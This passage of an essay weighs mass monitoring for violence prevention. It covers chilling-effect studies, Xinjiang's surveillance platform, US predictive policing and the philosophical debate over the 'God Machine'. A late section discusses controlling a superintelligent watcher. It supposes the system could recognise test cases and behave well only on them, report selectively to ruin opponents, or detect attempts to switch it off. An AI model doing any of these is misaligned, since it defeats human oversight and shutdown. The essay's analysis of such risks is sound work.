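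The biggest difficulty in applying the study to machine monitoring is that the Stasi did much more than watch. It ruined careers, imprisoned critics and turned people's friends against them. After reunification, many East Germans read their files and discovered who had reported on them. The study measures the combined effect of all this, and a good deal of the lost trust probably comes from betrayal by people they knew, whom a system that read everyone's messages would not need to recruit as informers.

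### People who stop asking for help

A forecaster would very much like to hear from a man who is frightened by his own violent thoughts, but the man has good reason to keep quiet if he thinks talking will bring the police.

The *Tarasoff* ruling, on which British Columbia relies in its lawsuit against OpenAI, raised this problem fifty years ago. After it, American states adopted different rules on when therapists may or must warn a patient's potential victims. In *Doing Their Duty* (2014), the economist Griffin Edwards used differences in when states adopted these rules to estimate that mandatory duties to warn increased homicides by about 5%, whereas the laws' supporters had expected a decrease. He attributes the increase to some patients avoiding treatment and some therapists avoiding the subject of violence. The figure is suggestive at most, because the states may have differed in other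 ways that he could not fully account for, and he did not observe any patients staying away.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose that 20 people who would otherwise attack somebody are willing to confide in a doctor or a chatbot, and that confiding is enough to dissuade half of them. Without monitoring, there are 10 attacks. With monitoring, the system stops half of the attacks that confiding didn't prevent, but a share *x* of the 20 no longer confide in anyone, and so get neither help nor a flag:

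Attacks with monitoring = 20 × (1 − x) × ½ × ½ + 20x = 5 + 15x

If monitoring scares nobody off confiding in a doctor, attacks fall from 10 to 5. If it scares off 30%, they fall only to 9.5. Above one third, monitoring causes more attacks than it prevents. The break-even point depends on how much confiding reduces attacks, and that reduction may be far less than half. The calculation counts only attacks, so it leaves out the many harmless people with violent thoughts who also stop talking to their doctors.

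If a forecaster used records of domestic violence victims, as Statewatch says the British homicide project did, a woman could also reasonably hesitate to report her husband for fear of raising her own risk score.

### The platform in Xinjiang

The Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) in Xinjiang is the closest existing case of a state watching a whole population to pick out individual threats. Some 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live in Xinjiang, a region of north-western China. In 2016 CETC, a state-owned military contractor, announced that the government had hired it to build a system that would combine data on people's everyday behaviour and flag unusual activity to predict terrorism.

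The Chinese government says it needs aggressive surveillance in Xinjiang to counter the "three forces" of separatism, terrorism and extremism. There were riots in Urumqi, the regional capital, in 2009, and a bomb attack on a market there in 2014. In 2019 officials claimed to have arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists in the region in five years. Nobody outside the government can check that number, because it controls information about the violence so tightly.

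Much of what outsiders know about the platform comes from the mobile app that officials use to communicate with it. For Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), a Berlin security company reverse-engineered a copy of the app. The investigators never logged in or saw the central system, so they could establish what information the app collects and what it flags as suspicious, but not everything the platform does with that information.

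The platform collects at least these kinds of data:

- The movements of phones, identity cards and vehicles, which it receives from checkpoints, cameras and devices that identify nearby phones and computers.
- Electricity use, visits to petrol stations and details of parcels, including X-ray images of them.
- Facts that officials gather in person, such as someone's height, blood type, car, bank account, relatives, religious practice and political affiliation.

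Since 2014 the authorities have sent 200,000 officials to visit people at home and watch them. The app does not require these officials to explain what the data are for or to ask permission to collect them. In a separate campaign, the authorities collected DNA, fingerprints and iris scans from every resident aged 12 to 65.

Human Rights Watch found a list of 36 types of people marked for special attention. A few had some connection with violence, such as the relatives of people who had blown themselves up. Others included people who had returned from abroad, used an abnormal amount of electricity, collected money for a mosque "with enthusiasm", or seldom used their front door. The app also treated 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp. Many of the platform's rules seem to have been very simple, such as investigating anyone driving a car registered to someone else.

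A leaked government bulletin from June 2017, in Inkyfada's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2019), gives the results for one week. In four prefectures in southern Xinjiang, the platform flagged 24,412 "suspicious persons":

| What officials did | People | Share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sent them to "education and training" | 15,683 | 64% |
| Could not detain them for the time being | 5,508 | 23% |
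| Put them under preventative surveillance | 2,096 | 9% |
| Detained them as criminal suspects | 706 | 3% |

The bulletin doesn't account for the other 419, and in the English translation the prefecture totals add up to 200 more than the stated total, so the figures are not exact. "Education and training" means the camps, where the authorities were holding up to a million people, by estimates that Human Rights Watch considers credible. The Irish Times' *China Cables* points out that officials decided almost everybody the system flagged was worth detaining. Human review therefore offered people in Xinjiang hardly any protection, whereas European officials checking a computer's matches on air passengers rejected at least five out of six.

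One reason may be that officials had to meet arrest quotas, which an official who had worked with the platform described in Human Rights Watch's *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020). To fill them, he said, his colleagues began arresting drunkards, lazy people and neighbours who quarrelled, and accused them of extremism. Later they grew tired of the endless alerts and prompted people to give harmless answers. This made the reviews unreliable both when they led to an arrest and when they cleared someone.

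The same investigation analysed a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees in Aksu prefecture, which gave the reason for each detention in a sentence or two. One woman had received four calls from her sister's foreign number. Another had visited one city and spent a night in another, four or five years before. A man had studied the Quran in the 1980s. Officials gave terrorism or extremism as the reason for about 10% of the detainees, but did not accuse even these people of committing, supporting or planning violence. About four in five of them were on the list because of something a relative had done. The entries are so short that they could have left out real evidence, but officials would probably have mentioned a plot if they had found one.

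*The Karakax List*, a study of another leaked file, covers 311 people from a single county. It reports that all of them had relatives who had gone abroad and not returned, and had spent time in a camp themselves.

Human Rights Watch's *China Phone Search Program Tramples Uyghur Rights* (2023) reports that police in Urumqi searched 1.2 million phones nearly 11 million times in nine months, looking for any of 50,000 files they considered violent or terrorist. The searches found matching files on about 1,400 phones, or roughly one in 860. According to the excerpt in China Digital Times' *Xinjiang Police Use Quran Verses To Flag Uyghurs For Interrogation*, 57% of the matching files appeared to be common religious material, such as readings from the Quran.

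In Xinjiang, the effect on speech went far beyond a fall in page views. Many former residents told Human Rights Watch that they avoided saying anything of substance to their families or neighbours because nobody knew exactly what the authorities had banned. The authorities seem to have regarded this as an achievement. In another leaked bulletin, described by the Irish Times, they reported that they had curbed the growth of communication within the region and with the outside world.

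China's embassy in London replied that there were no detention camps, only vocational centres "established for the prevention of terrorism", according to ICIJ, the international journalists' consortium that led the reporting on the leak. The government called the documents "pure fabrication and fake news". Human Rights Watch nevertheless considers the Aksu list authentic, partly because Uyghurs abroad recognised 18 close relatives on it.

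The platform may have prevented some attacks, but nobody can estimate how many without independent records of the violence. Human Rights Watch concluded from the app that stopping genuine terrorism was not one of the platform's main aims. If that is right, we can learn little from Xinjiang about how well monitoring prevents violence, though we can still learn a lot about what a government can do once it has the data.

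### How purposes spread

Human Rights Watch found that officials were also using the policing platform to vet applicants for police jobs and poverty relief, to choose model members of the Communist Party, and to select Uyghurs for a scheme that sends workers to factories elsewhere in China. Applicants for poverty relief therefore underwent the same vetting that could send people to a camp. People could also come under suspicion for refusing government benefits without an apparent reason, which was on the list of 36 suspicious types.

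Monitoring can also spread to new purposes in a country with independent courts and a free press. On 8 September 2026, 404 Media's *A Secretive DHS 'Predictive Policing' Unit is Analyzing Americans' Financial Habits* revealed that the US Border Patrol runs Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams, which analyse people's financial activity and pass tips to local police. The police then stop drivers whom nobody suspects of a specific crime. Journalists have located the teams near Spokane, Washington, and Laredo, Texas.

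In May, a highway patrol officer in Montana pulled over Kyle Olson after a tip from a Border Patrol analyst. The analyst had looked at Olson's criminal history and found "financial activity patterns commonly associated with illicit narcotics activity", as quoted in Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Is Using Your Financial Data*. The officer told Olson that something was obstructing his licence plate, and searched the car. He found cannabis, which Olson was bringing home to Wisconsin from his job at a licensed cannabis farm in California, according to The New Republic's *Secret DHS Unit Pulling People Over Based on Their Financial Data*. Prosecutors charged Olson with driving under the influence and possessing marijuana with intent to distribute.

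The interviewer in WVIA's *A look at the secretive unit inside Department of Homeland Security* (2026) suggests that the method worked, which is a fair reading. Joseph Cox, who wrote the original report, accepts the point but mentions a driver in Texas whose car the police searched aggressively although he had done nothing wrong. Two cases can't show how often the tips are right. For that, the agency would have to publish the number of stops and how many turned up something. It won't discuss its methods or data sources, and says only that the work complies with the law and privacy protections.

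US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) was using financial records to help look for drugs on an interior highway. It has declined to say whether it obtains warrants, and EPIC's *CBP's Predictive Policing Units Have Financial Data* criticizes it for not explaining how it acquired the records. CBP may not have needed a warrant, because the US Supreme Court held in *United States v. Miller* (1976) that people have little claim to privacy in records they voluntarily gave their bank. But few drivers probably opened a bank account expecting it to affect whether the police pull them over.

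The financial analysis joined an earlier programme that monitors drivers. PBS's *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with 'suspicious' travel patterns* (2025), an Associated Press investigation, describes a nationwide network of cameras that reads the number plates of millions of drivers. An algorithm flags vehicles based on their origin, destination and route.

None of this resembles Xinjiang in scale or cruelty. Olson has legal remedies, a judge will hear his case, and a journalist could publish the document that exposed the tip. But in both countries officials found new uses for data because it already existed and using it again took little extra effort. A system that prevents murder would hold the most useful data of all, and each time a government allowed that data to be used for one crime, there would always be a slightly less serious crime it could be used for next.

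### Would a better watcher cost less?

Supporters of monitoring have good replies to some of this. People get used to cameras in shops and searches at airports. The measured effects can also be modest. A 30% drop in views of 48 articles affects a small part of what people read and makes few lives much worse. Above all, the worst harms come from bad watchers. A benevolent superintelligence would not set arrest quotas, detain a woman for answering her sister's calls, or betray its citizens to a jealous neighbour.

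The Wikipedia study applies to a benevolent watcher more directly than the others do. As far as readers knew, the NSA had not punished anyone for reading about car bombs, yet they read less about such topics. Uncertainty about what a watcher might do can deter people, so a superintelligence would have to earn their confidence before its good intentions made a difference. It might manage that, but Penney's data end about a year after the disclosures, so they can't show what happens after twenty years in which no one has suffered for reading an article.

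Adapting to surveillance can also do harm. Someone who has learned never to mention politics on the phone may stop noticing the rule but still avoid the subject. In Xinjiang, even giving up a smartphone, a sensible way to adapt, put people among the platform's 36 suspicious types. The Stasi study is the strongest evidence that such effects can last, because it found lower trust years after the surveillance had ended.

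The Stasi result's relevance to machine monitoring depends on why people lost trust. If they mainly feared that a friend might be an informer, the loss could be much smaller with a machine that needed no informers. If they lost trust because they had to guard what they said to everyone, the loss might be just as large. Lichter and colleagues can't separate the two explanations, because the places with more watching also had more betrayal.

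Xinjiang is most useful as evidence of what would happen if a benevolent watcher were replaced, and least useful as evidence of how that watcher would behave. The platform kept its suspicious types in a list, so replacing "plans an attack" with "collects money for a mosque" requires no new cameras. A superintelligence might refuse to make the change, and that would be a real safeguard. But if it can refuse its operators, people have to rely on its goodwill. Otherwise, they have to rely on the operators and all their successors.

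### Secrecy or consent

The one way to avoid the chilling effect altogether is to keep the monitoring secret. The NSA was already monitoring the internet in May 2013, but Wikipedia's readers kept reading about terrorism because they didn't know. Secret monitoring would not frighten patients away from their doctors either.

But people can't consent to monitoring they don't know about, and voters can't repeal it. People it harms can't complain, because they can't tell what caused the harm. Secrecy also only postpones the chilling effect, since the monitoring may become public. Readers who found out in June 2013 learned about the monitoring and its concealment together, and the concealment may well have made their reaction worse.

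A system that acts on its forecasts would be particularly hard to keep secret. In the imaginary country, officials would visit or question about 63,000 flagged people a year, and would have to give each of them some other reason, which in most cases would be a lie. The officer did this when he told Olson about his licence plate. Investigators call the practice parallel construction. They learn of a suspect from a source they want to hide, then build a second trail of evidence that appears to explain how they found him.

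A parliament could compromise between full secrecy and full disclosure by debating the system openly, setting out in law what it may look for, and keeping only its technical methods confidential. The public would then have consented in general terms. But people would also know that a machine was reading their messages, so some of the chilling effect would return. The size of that effect would probably depend on whether people believed the legal limits would last.

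## Asking whether a flawless machine watcher still intrudes

Most of the harms described so far came from watchers who were mistaken, cruel or disloyal. To find out whether monitoring is objectionable in itself, we can imagine a watcher that makes no mistakes, has no selfish aims, and never shows any human what it reads.

In *Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine* (2012), the philosophers Julian Savulescu and Ingmar Persson imagined the God Machine, a computer that reads everyone's intentions and changes them only when someone is about to do grave harm.

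### What the God Machine does

Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, restate the design:

- The machine monitors all the mental states of every human being.
- It acts when someone is about to decide on a grossly immoral act, such as murder, torture or rape, or has just decided on one.
- It then makes the person change their mind or forget the whole idea, within nanoseconds and without their noticing.
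- It leaves smaller wrongs such as petty theft alone. Persson and Savulescu consider any interference with freedom bad in itself, so only the prevention of something worse can justify it.

They doubt anyone will build such a machine in the foreseeable future, if ever. They want to know whether the revulsion most people feel at the idea has a rational basis.

The machine avoids most of the problems with forecasting because it acts only once a decision is forming. It detects intentions, so it doesn't need to predict in January who will get into a fight in March, and no police officer has to reach the attacker in time. In the imaginary country of 60 million adults and 3,000 killings a year, it could stop every intentional killing by changing about 3,000 minds, but it would have to read the minds of all 60 million adults to find them.

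Persson and Savulescu argue that most freedom survives because the machine blocks so few acts, and because people who never decide on such an act still make all their own decisions. They support the second point with a case based on a paper by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A mechanism in a woman's brain would force her to decide rightly if she started to decide wrongly, but she decides rightly for her own reasons, so the mechanism never operates. They conclude that she deserves as much praise as anyone else, because her responsibility depends on how she actually reached her decision.

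The bioethicist John Harris compares her to someone locked in a room without knowing it, who is not free to leave. Persson and Savulescu agree that she can't leave, but answer that if she wants to stay, she stays freely, since the lock doesn't influence her decision. This seems right, and it should remain true even if everyone knows about the God Machine, because a woman who has never wanted to kill anybody still has her own reasons for not doing so.

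The argument doesn't cover the 3,000 people whose minds the machine changes. Although they can't complain about being stopped, they can object to how the machine does it. If a police officer grabs a man's arm, the man knows what he was about to do and why he was stopped. After the God Machine changes his mind, he wrongly believes the decision was his own, so he can neither contest what happened nor ask for help with whatever made him want to kill. A machine that read his mind in the same way but only jammed his gun would save the same victim. This is therefore an objection to one design, which supporters of monitoring could give up.

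### The freedom to fall

In his best-known objection, Harris borrows a phrase from Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God creates human beings "free to fall". Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, argues that being good means choosing for reasons, not merely doing no evil. His earlier paper, *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010), recommends education, upbringing and better general reasoning as the reliable ways to make people more moral, and all of these leave the choice to the person.

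Harris also objects that the God Machine would prevent people from learning from their moral mistakes. Persson and Savulescu reply that people could still learn from petty theft and tax evasion, and that whatever a murderer learns does not justify the victim's death. They quote Ivan in Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*, who describes a couple's systematic abuse of their small daughter and asks why anyone should know good and evil if it requires such suffering.

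Harris likens life under the machine to slavery, but Persson and Savulescu compare it to living under laws, which restrict everyone without making people in decent states slaves. They admit that the machine goes further, since people can break a law and risk punishment but could not do what the machine prevents. They think the horror of those acts justifies the difference. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a review of the debate, quotes the claim in their 2012 paper that any loss of freedom "would be outweighed by the fact that there are no victims". The review also quotes a critic, Bronstein, who doubts that moral perfection is worth the harm to human autonomy. That objection applies better to more ambitious schemes, because the God Machine leaves people free to be selfish, disloyal and unkind.

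Michael Hauskeller (2017), in *Is It Desirable to Be Able to Do the Undesirable?*, defends the bolder view that the bad can sometimes be better than the good. A world in which people are free to do evil, and some do, could be better than one in which nobody can. He calls the puzzle the Little Alex problem, after the violent teenager in *A Clockwork Orange* whom the state conditions to feel sick at the thought of violence. The philosopher John Danaher points out in a blog post, *Moral enhancement and moral freedom* (2016), that such arguments have much in common with theists' explanations of why a good God permits evil.

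An obvious difficulty with Hauskeller's view is that one person gets the freedom and another is harmed by it. It is hard to see how a killer's single choice could be worth more than all the choices his victim would have made in the rest of her life.

In *Moral Enhancement and Moral Freedom*, Danaher (2018) replies to Hauskeller that moral freedom isn't good in itself. He calls it an "axiological catalyst", which seems to mean that it makes good acts better and bad acts worse. If so, a murder is worse because the killer chose it freely, and preventing it destroys nothing of value. The machine might make refraining from murder a little less admirable, but few people want much credit for that.

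Pugh (2017), in *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*, says that "freedom to fall" can mean either the freedom to do wrong or the freedom to choose wrong. A machine that only jammed guns would leave people free to choose murder, whereas the God Machine takes away that choice as well. Pugh suggests that an Aristotelian reading of the objection may help Harris answer the God Machine argument. But he thinks Harris would still have to explain why this freedom matters more than moral behaviour, and neither Harris nor Hauskeller seems to have a convincing answer when that behaviour is not murdering people.

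*Objections to the God machine thought experiment* raises two further problems. The first is whether the machine's intervention makes sense, since intentions depend on beliefs and desires. Suppose a man believes that his brother ruined him and wants him dead. If the machine deletes only his intention to kill, the belief and the desire may produce it again. The machine would then have to keep deleting it or rewrite much more of his mind, so its interference would no longer be as narrow. The second problem is that people who refrained from a terrible act couldn't tell whether they deserved praise. Frankfurt's case shows that they may deserve it, but no person would know whether the machine had intervened.

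These are all objections to changing people's minds. If a machine read every mind but only warned the intended victim or called the police, everyone would remain free to fall, and most of Harris and Hauskeller's objections would no longer apply. The machine would still be reading the minds of 59,997,000 people who were never going to kill anyone, and a critic would need an argument about privacy or power to object to that.

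### Whether a machine can learn a secret

Philosophers disagree about what it takes to lose privacy. On a *control account*, a woman loses privacy when she can no longer control who learns about her, even if nobody looks, while on an *access account* she loses it only when somebody learns something about her. In *Government Surveillance and Why Defining Privacy Matters in a Post-Snowden World*, Macnish (2018) defends the access account with the example of a man who leaves his diary in a café and returns half an hour later to find it on a stranger's table.

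| What the stranger does | Access account | Control account | Other harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the diary shut and returns it | No loss of privacy | Loss of privacy | None, apart from a moment's panic |
| Reads it and never uses what she learns | Loss | Loss | None |
| Reads it and blackmails him | Loss | Loss | Blackmail |
| Leaves it unread, pretends otherwise and blackmails him | No loss | Loss | Blackmail |

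In the top row, the stranger guards the diary because she knows how intimate her own is. Macnish thinks it absurd to say she has taken the man's privacy. In the bottom row, the man keeps his privacy but suffers more than he would have if someone had read the diary and kept quiet. Macnish therefore thinks that losing control is different from losing privacy and can be worse.

He draws the same conclusion about the NSA. If it stored emails that no analyst opened, it didn't violate the senders' privacy. But it made them vulnerable, because an organisation that holds someone's secrets can benefit from using them in ways that harm that person. People who can't find out whether the state has looked will sensibly behave as if it has.

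On the control account, which Macnish thinks Julie Inness defends most thoroughly, a superintelligence that holds everyone's messages has already deprived everyone of privacy, because it can learn anything about anyone. The access account gives a less clear answer. The NSA left most of the messages it collected unopened, but the God Machine opens every one, so the answer depends on whether a machine counts as a reader.

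Elliott and Soifer (2022), in *AI Technologies, Privacy, and Security*, argue that a flawless machine watcher does not intrude on privacy. They think privacy matters because people care how others see them. For example, a man who wants his colleagues to find him witty chooses what to tell them, and may learn from their reactions that he isn't very funny. People come to understand themselves partly through such attempts, and Elliott and Soifer consider this process important to autonomy. The process depends on people knowing more about themselves than others do. In their view, an observer affects privacy only if it can attach meaning to what it sees, so a woman loses privacy if her neighbour watches her, but not if the neighbour's cat does. They think AI systems, like the cat, can't attach such meaning. An AI system can still hurt her, for example by lowering her credit rating, but they classify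 that as harm to her security.

This is plausible for a credit-scoring program but much harder to believe of a superintelligence, which would have to distinguish a death threat from a line in a crime novel, or grief from a plan for revenge. It could also discuss what it had read with the person who wrote it. The philosopher John Searle argued that no computer understands anything merely by running a program, however intelligent its answers. Even if he is right, a machine that could accurately describe a man's secret shame, and treat him differently because of it, would seem to have learned something about him in a sense he cared about.

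Some people would still mind the machine much less than a human. A woman undressing might be horrified to see a man at the window but only mildly annoyed by a security robot, however clever it is. Embarrassment seems to need an audience, and whether a superintelligence counts as one probably depends on its other roles. If it read everyone's messages and never spoke to anybody, it would hardly be an audience. But if it also taught people's children, treated their illnesses and decided whether to hire them, its opinion of them would matter more than most neighbours'. Elliott and Soifer accept that people can't shape how they appear to someone who already knows everything about them, so on their theory a superintelligence that people dealt with every day would probably take away a good deal of privacy.

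Müller (2009), in *Would You Mind Being Watched by Machines?*, tries to show that privacy suffers whether or not the machine understands:

1. Agencies use machines to analyse people's data.
2. A machine either understands what it analyses or does not.
3. If it does, it breaches privacy.
4. If it does not, a human has to complete the analysis and so breaches privacy.
5. Either way, the analysis breaches privacy.

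Step 4 is the weak point, because the human reads only what the machine passes on. OpenAI's staff, for example, read only flagged conversations. In the imaginary country, the imperfect system that flagged about 63,000 people would expose roughly 0.1% of adults to a human reader. Under Müller's argument, the other 99.9% have a complaint only if the machine understands them. The argument is therefore weak against today's simpler filters but stronger against a superintelligence.

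Müller tests his argument on a "totally benevolent agency", so it does not rely on malice. He treats privacy as a right rather than a benefit to be traded against others, and holds that only the person's consent or rules that a society has agreed on can override it. He also argues that a machine's flag cannot by itself justify a human in looking further, because so many of the people flagged are innocent. That objection would not apply to a flawless machine.

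### Working out a secret from public facts

A superintelligence might learn many secrets without reading anything private, just as language models have identified pseudonymous Hacker News users from their posts. Suppose Alice writes online that she has gone off coffee, left her running club and started looking for a bigger flat. A system infers that she is pregnant, though she has told nobody. It used only what she chose to publish, so it may seem to have done nothing wrong.

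Benedict Rumbold and James Wilson disagree with this reasoning in "Privacy Rights and Public Information" (2019), arguing that people can keep a right to privacy over private facts that others infer from public ones. Alice agreed to let people know about the coffee, but that doesn't mean she agreed to let them know about the pregnancy. She may not have realised that anyone could connect the two.

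A difficulty with this view is that people often draw such conclusions without meaning to. A doctor on a bus who recognises the early signs of a disease in a stranger has done nothing wrong. Elliott and Soifer distinguish a *loss* of privacy, which occurs when someone comes across a fact by chance, from a *violation*, which occurs when someone deliberately and improperly seeks it out. Macnish contrasts a passer-by who overhears a couple through an open window with a spy who points a laser microphone at a closed one. A system that searches everybody's posts for hidden facts resembles the spy in its purpose, even though anyone can read the posts.

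If that is right, a superintelligence can intrude even without cameras and wiretaps, and rules about data collection would miss much of the problem. A rule against noticing things would be useless, because the system may draw the conclusion as soon as it reads the words. But a law could limit what the system looks for, records and acts on. For example, it could require the system to look for signs of serious violence and ignore pregnancies.

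The system's operators would find even that hard to accept. Pregnancy, debt, an affair or a new diagnosis may each affect how much danger a woman faces from a violent partner. Almost any secret could slightly improve the forecast for someone, so operators under pressure to prevent every killing would have a reason to make the system work out every secret.

### The comparison with God

Billions of people already believe in an all-knowing God. Persson and Savulescu argue that anyone comfortable with such a God should not object to the God Machine on grounds of privacy. If human beings have a right to privacy, God violates it just by being omniscient, and so can't be perfectly good. They suggest that people may have no such right, in which case the God Machine doesn't violate one either.

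They add that nobody ever complains about God violating people's privacy, but philosophers of religion had been discussing that complaint since at least 1992. In *Divine Omniscience and Human Privacy*, Lackey presents a dilemma: a God who knows everything violates a human right, and a God who holds back from knowing can't be the perfect judge.

Falls-Corbitt and McLain argue in *God and Privacy* (1992) that God respects people's privacy by refraining from knowing certain things. Davison criticises their arguments in *Privacy and Control* (1997). In *Divine omniscience, privacy, and the state* (2017), Elliott and Soifer accept that if people have a right to privacy, God seems to violate it constantly, and they offer both an excuse and a justification for this.

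A machine could try Falls-Corbitt and McLain's solution by not looking at most of what it could see. Lackey's dilemma would then arise in practice, because the less the machine looked at, the more attackers it would miss, and it couldn't determine that a private thought was harmless without looking at it. As a partial solution, a simple filter could examine everything, and the superintelligence could open only what the filter picked out. The filter would be much closer to Elliott and Soifer's cat than the superintelligence would be, but it would miss any attacker whose writing looked ordinary.

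Watching by a machine is harder to excuse than watching by God. To excuse someone is to accept that they did something wrong but deny that they were to blame, perhaps because they couldn't help it. If God is omniscient by nature, God can't choose not to know, whereas engineers choose what a machine reads. To justify an act is to claim that it was right in the circumstances. The God Machine's watching may be easier to justify than God's, because the machine uses its information to save people. Persson and Savulescu stress that God has the power to stop the torture of a child and never uses it.

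They also consider the reply that people can trust God completely, whereas a machine might malfunction. They answer that a God who permits atrocities is not obviously more trustworthy than the machine. That may be fair as a comparison of reliability, but believers don't think that a government, a company or a hacker could alter God's aims, whereas someone might alter the machine's. Reichel's *Worldmaking knowledge* uses the doctrine of omniscience to question whether privacy is the biggest issue with digital systems that know more than any human could. What a flawless watcher could do with its knowledge seems a more serious problem than the loss of privacy.

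### The benevolent master

Philip Pettit is the best-known modern defender of the republican idea of freedom, which goes back to ancient Rome and is unrelated to the American party. His standard example is a slave whose kind master never gives an order he minds. The slave may live much as he likes until he dies, but Pettit still considers him unfree because he lives that way only as long as the master allows it, a condition Pettit calls domination.

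The philosopher Robert Sparrow uses this idea against Savulescu and Persson in *Better living through chemistry* (2014). He argues that the God Machine may make people unfree even though it would intervene only if they chose to act immorally. Andrew Roberts gives a republican account of privacy. He argues that people who know a lot about someone gain power over that person, so a loss of privacy can leave someone dominated even if they never find out about the loss.

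This account applies to everyone the machine reads, not only to those whose minds it changes. It also doesn't depend on whether a machine can understand, because a superintelligence, unlike the neighbour's cat, could use what it sees whether or not it is conscious. The complaint doesn't require error or malice either.

Critics of republicanism, including Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, think freedom depends on how likely interference is. If the machine were certain never to interfere except to stop a murder, they would see little loss of freedom in its power to do more. The thought experiment assumes this certainty, but nobody would have it in real life. Even someone who agrees with Carter and Kramer would therefore have to account for the chance that the machine, or whoever controls it, will change.

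Supporters of the machine can also use the republican argument, since a violent husband dominates his wife. The God Machine would end that domination, because he could no longer seriously hurt her and both of them would know it. She would exchange a master who beats her for one that, as far as she can tell, does nothing to her. It would be strange to call that a loss of freedom. Many other people also live in some fear of a partner, a relative or a gang.

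More depends on a single master under the God Machine than in the woman's marriage. Her husband controls one household, and in a decent state she can at least try to leave him or call the police. If the God Machine's aims changed, nobody would have anywhere to go or anyone to call for help.

### Enforcing rules on the watcher

Republicans accept power when the people subject to it control it. Pettit gives the example of a man who wants to drink less and hands a friend the key to his alcohol cupboard, with instructions to return it only at 24 hours' notice. When the friend refuses to return the key that evening, he interferes with the man but does not dominate him, because he is following the man's own instructions and the man can end the arrangement. In Pettit's view, laws can work the same way if citizens share control over them. A watcher that examined everyone under rules that people could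 enforce would therefore not dominate them.

This is a strong reply to Sparrow, and the courts already apply something like it. The European judges who allowed the screening of air passengers insisted on rules fixed in advance, human review and a way to challenge a match. To enforce such rules, people have to be able to do three things:

- find out that the watcher has broken a rule
- get an independent body to decide the matter
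- stop the watcher, and undo what it did, if the decision goes against it

Harris asked how anyone could regulate, challenge or review the God Machine. Persson and Savulescu answer that a democratically elected assembly could review it regularly. The assembly would decide borderline cases, and if an act became common, it could add that act to the forbidden list. Some acts, such as torturing and killing innocent people, would always be forbidden, and others would always be permitted. If members were about to change either permanent category, the machine would interfere with their decision. Persson and Savulescu defend this limit on democracy by pointing out that Germany elected Hitler in 1933.

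The historical example is poor, because the president appointed Hitler as chancellor and his party never won a majority in a free election. It is still reasonable to put some rules beyond the reach of a majority, and ordinary constitutions do so. Germany's present constitution forbids any amendment that would abolish the protection of human dignity. But a German politician can still propose such an amendment, argue for it and vote for it, and people can criticise and eventually replace the judges who would strike it down. The God Machine would change the same politician's mind without his noticing. If the original lists contained a mistake, the people best placed to correct it would be unable to decide to do so.

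The machine's abilities also undermine each of the three conditions. It changes people's minds without their noticing, so a person whose mind it had wrongly changed would not know to report it. It could change the judges' minds too. It would detect anyone's intention to switch it off as soon as they formed it. Its designers could forbid it to act on what it found, but people would then depend on the machine to obey, and the rules were supposed to remove that kind of dependence.

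The designers might instead exempt a group of overseers, whose minds the machine couldn't read or alter. This would make enforcement possible, but only by giving the overseers enormous power over everyone else. They could also plan a murder unobserved. A large and changing group, perhaps chosen by lot like a jury, would be harder to corrupt than a small permanent one, but the machine could still influence new members before they joined.

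A superintelligence much less powerful than the God Machine would be easier to control. It might be able to read messages but not minds, and to act only by sending reports to a court. Outside engineers could keep complete records of its reports and test it with invented cases. Independent systems built by rival organisations could check its work. Parliament could require it to shut down every year unless a majority voted to renew it, so that shutting it down would not depend on any action it could prevent.

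All of this would help, but it wouldn't guarantee control over a system much more intelligent than its inspectors. The system might recognise the test cases and behave well only on those. It could choose which true reports to send, and ruin an opponent without reporting anything false. The rival systems might share its faults, and people would have to trust at least one of them to report accurately on the others. Whether anyone can solve these problems is partly a technical question, and nobody yet knows how to prove that a superintelligence will obey its rules.

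For an ordinary police computer, the republican reply works when courts and parliaments do their jobs. For a superintelligence, it works only if people keep the ability to discover breaches and shut the system down, which is more likely if the system has fewer powers. Supporters of the God Machine would therefore have to give up some of the protection that made it attractive. A system that can only report to a court will sometimes report too late to prevent harm, and one that can't read minds will miss people who never write down their plans.

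## Looking for less intrusive ways to prevent the same harm

A watcher with fewer powers would miss some attackers, but measures other than monitoring might stop them. In the third part of Reed's proportionality test, courts ask whether a less intrusive measure could have been used without unacceptably compromising the objective. The wording allows the alternative to be somewhat less effective than monitoring everyone.

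Less intrusive measures also weaken the case for monitoring when they would prevent some of the same killings. In the imaginary country with 3,000 killings a year, a monitoring system whose five steps each worked 80% of the time prevented about 980. Suppose less intrusive measures would prevent 600, including 400 of those 980. Monitoring would then prevent about 580 more, and only those additional lives saved could justify it.

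| Measure | What it has to observe | What it misses | Who could abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring suspects only | People against whom there is already evidence | Attackers who gave nobody a reason to suspect them | Officials who invent or stretch a suspicion |
| Watching dangerous materials | Sales and shipments of guns, explosives and poisons | Fists, kitchen knives and cars | Officials who add ordinary goods to the list |
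| Protecting likely victims | The victim's situation and whoever comes near | Attacks on strangers | Anyone who obtains the victim's location |
| Stopping acts in progress | Nearly everything, all the time | Harms that its rules leave out | Whoever writes the rules, or the system itself |
| Voluntary monitoring | People who agree to it | Attackers who refuse | Anyone who can make refusal costly |

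### Starting from a suspicion

In ordinary policing, investigators need some evidence against someone before they read that person's messages. *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* gives the example of two people whom police suspect of planning an armed robbery because of verifiable conversations in dark web groups about buying guns. An AI system then combines number-plate records of the suspects' cars with information about where robberies are likely, and nobody examines the other drivers.

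But the cameras recorded the other drivers' number plates because nobody knew beforehand which two cars would matter. The NSA's telephone programme had the same weakness, since each search began with a suspicious number but drew on nearly everyone's call records. A rule requiring suspicion before a search therefore protects people much better if it also applies to collecting the records, for example by requiring the police to ask a telephone company for one suspect's records.

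The Southport attack suggests that this approach could prevent more harm than it now does, since the authorities already had ample grounds to investigate the attacker. Its weakness is that the grounds for suspicion often come from harm to an earlier victim. A woman may have to suffer threats or an assault before anyone investigates the man responsible.

### Watching materials and places

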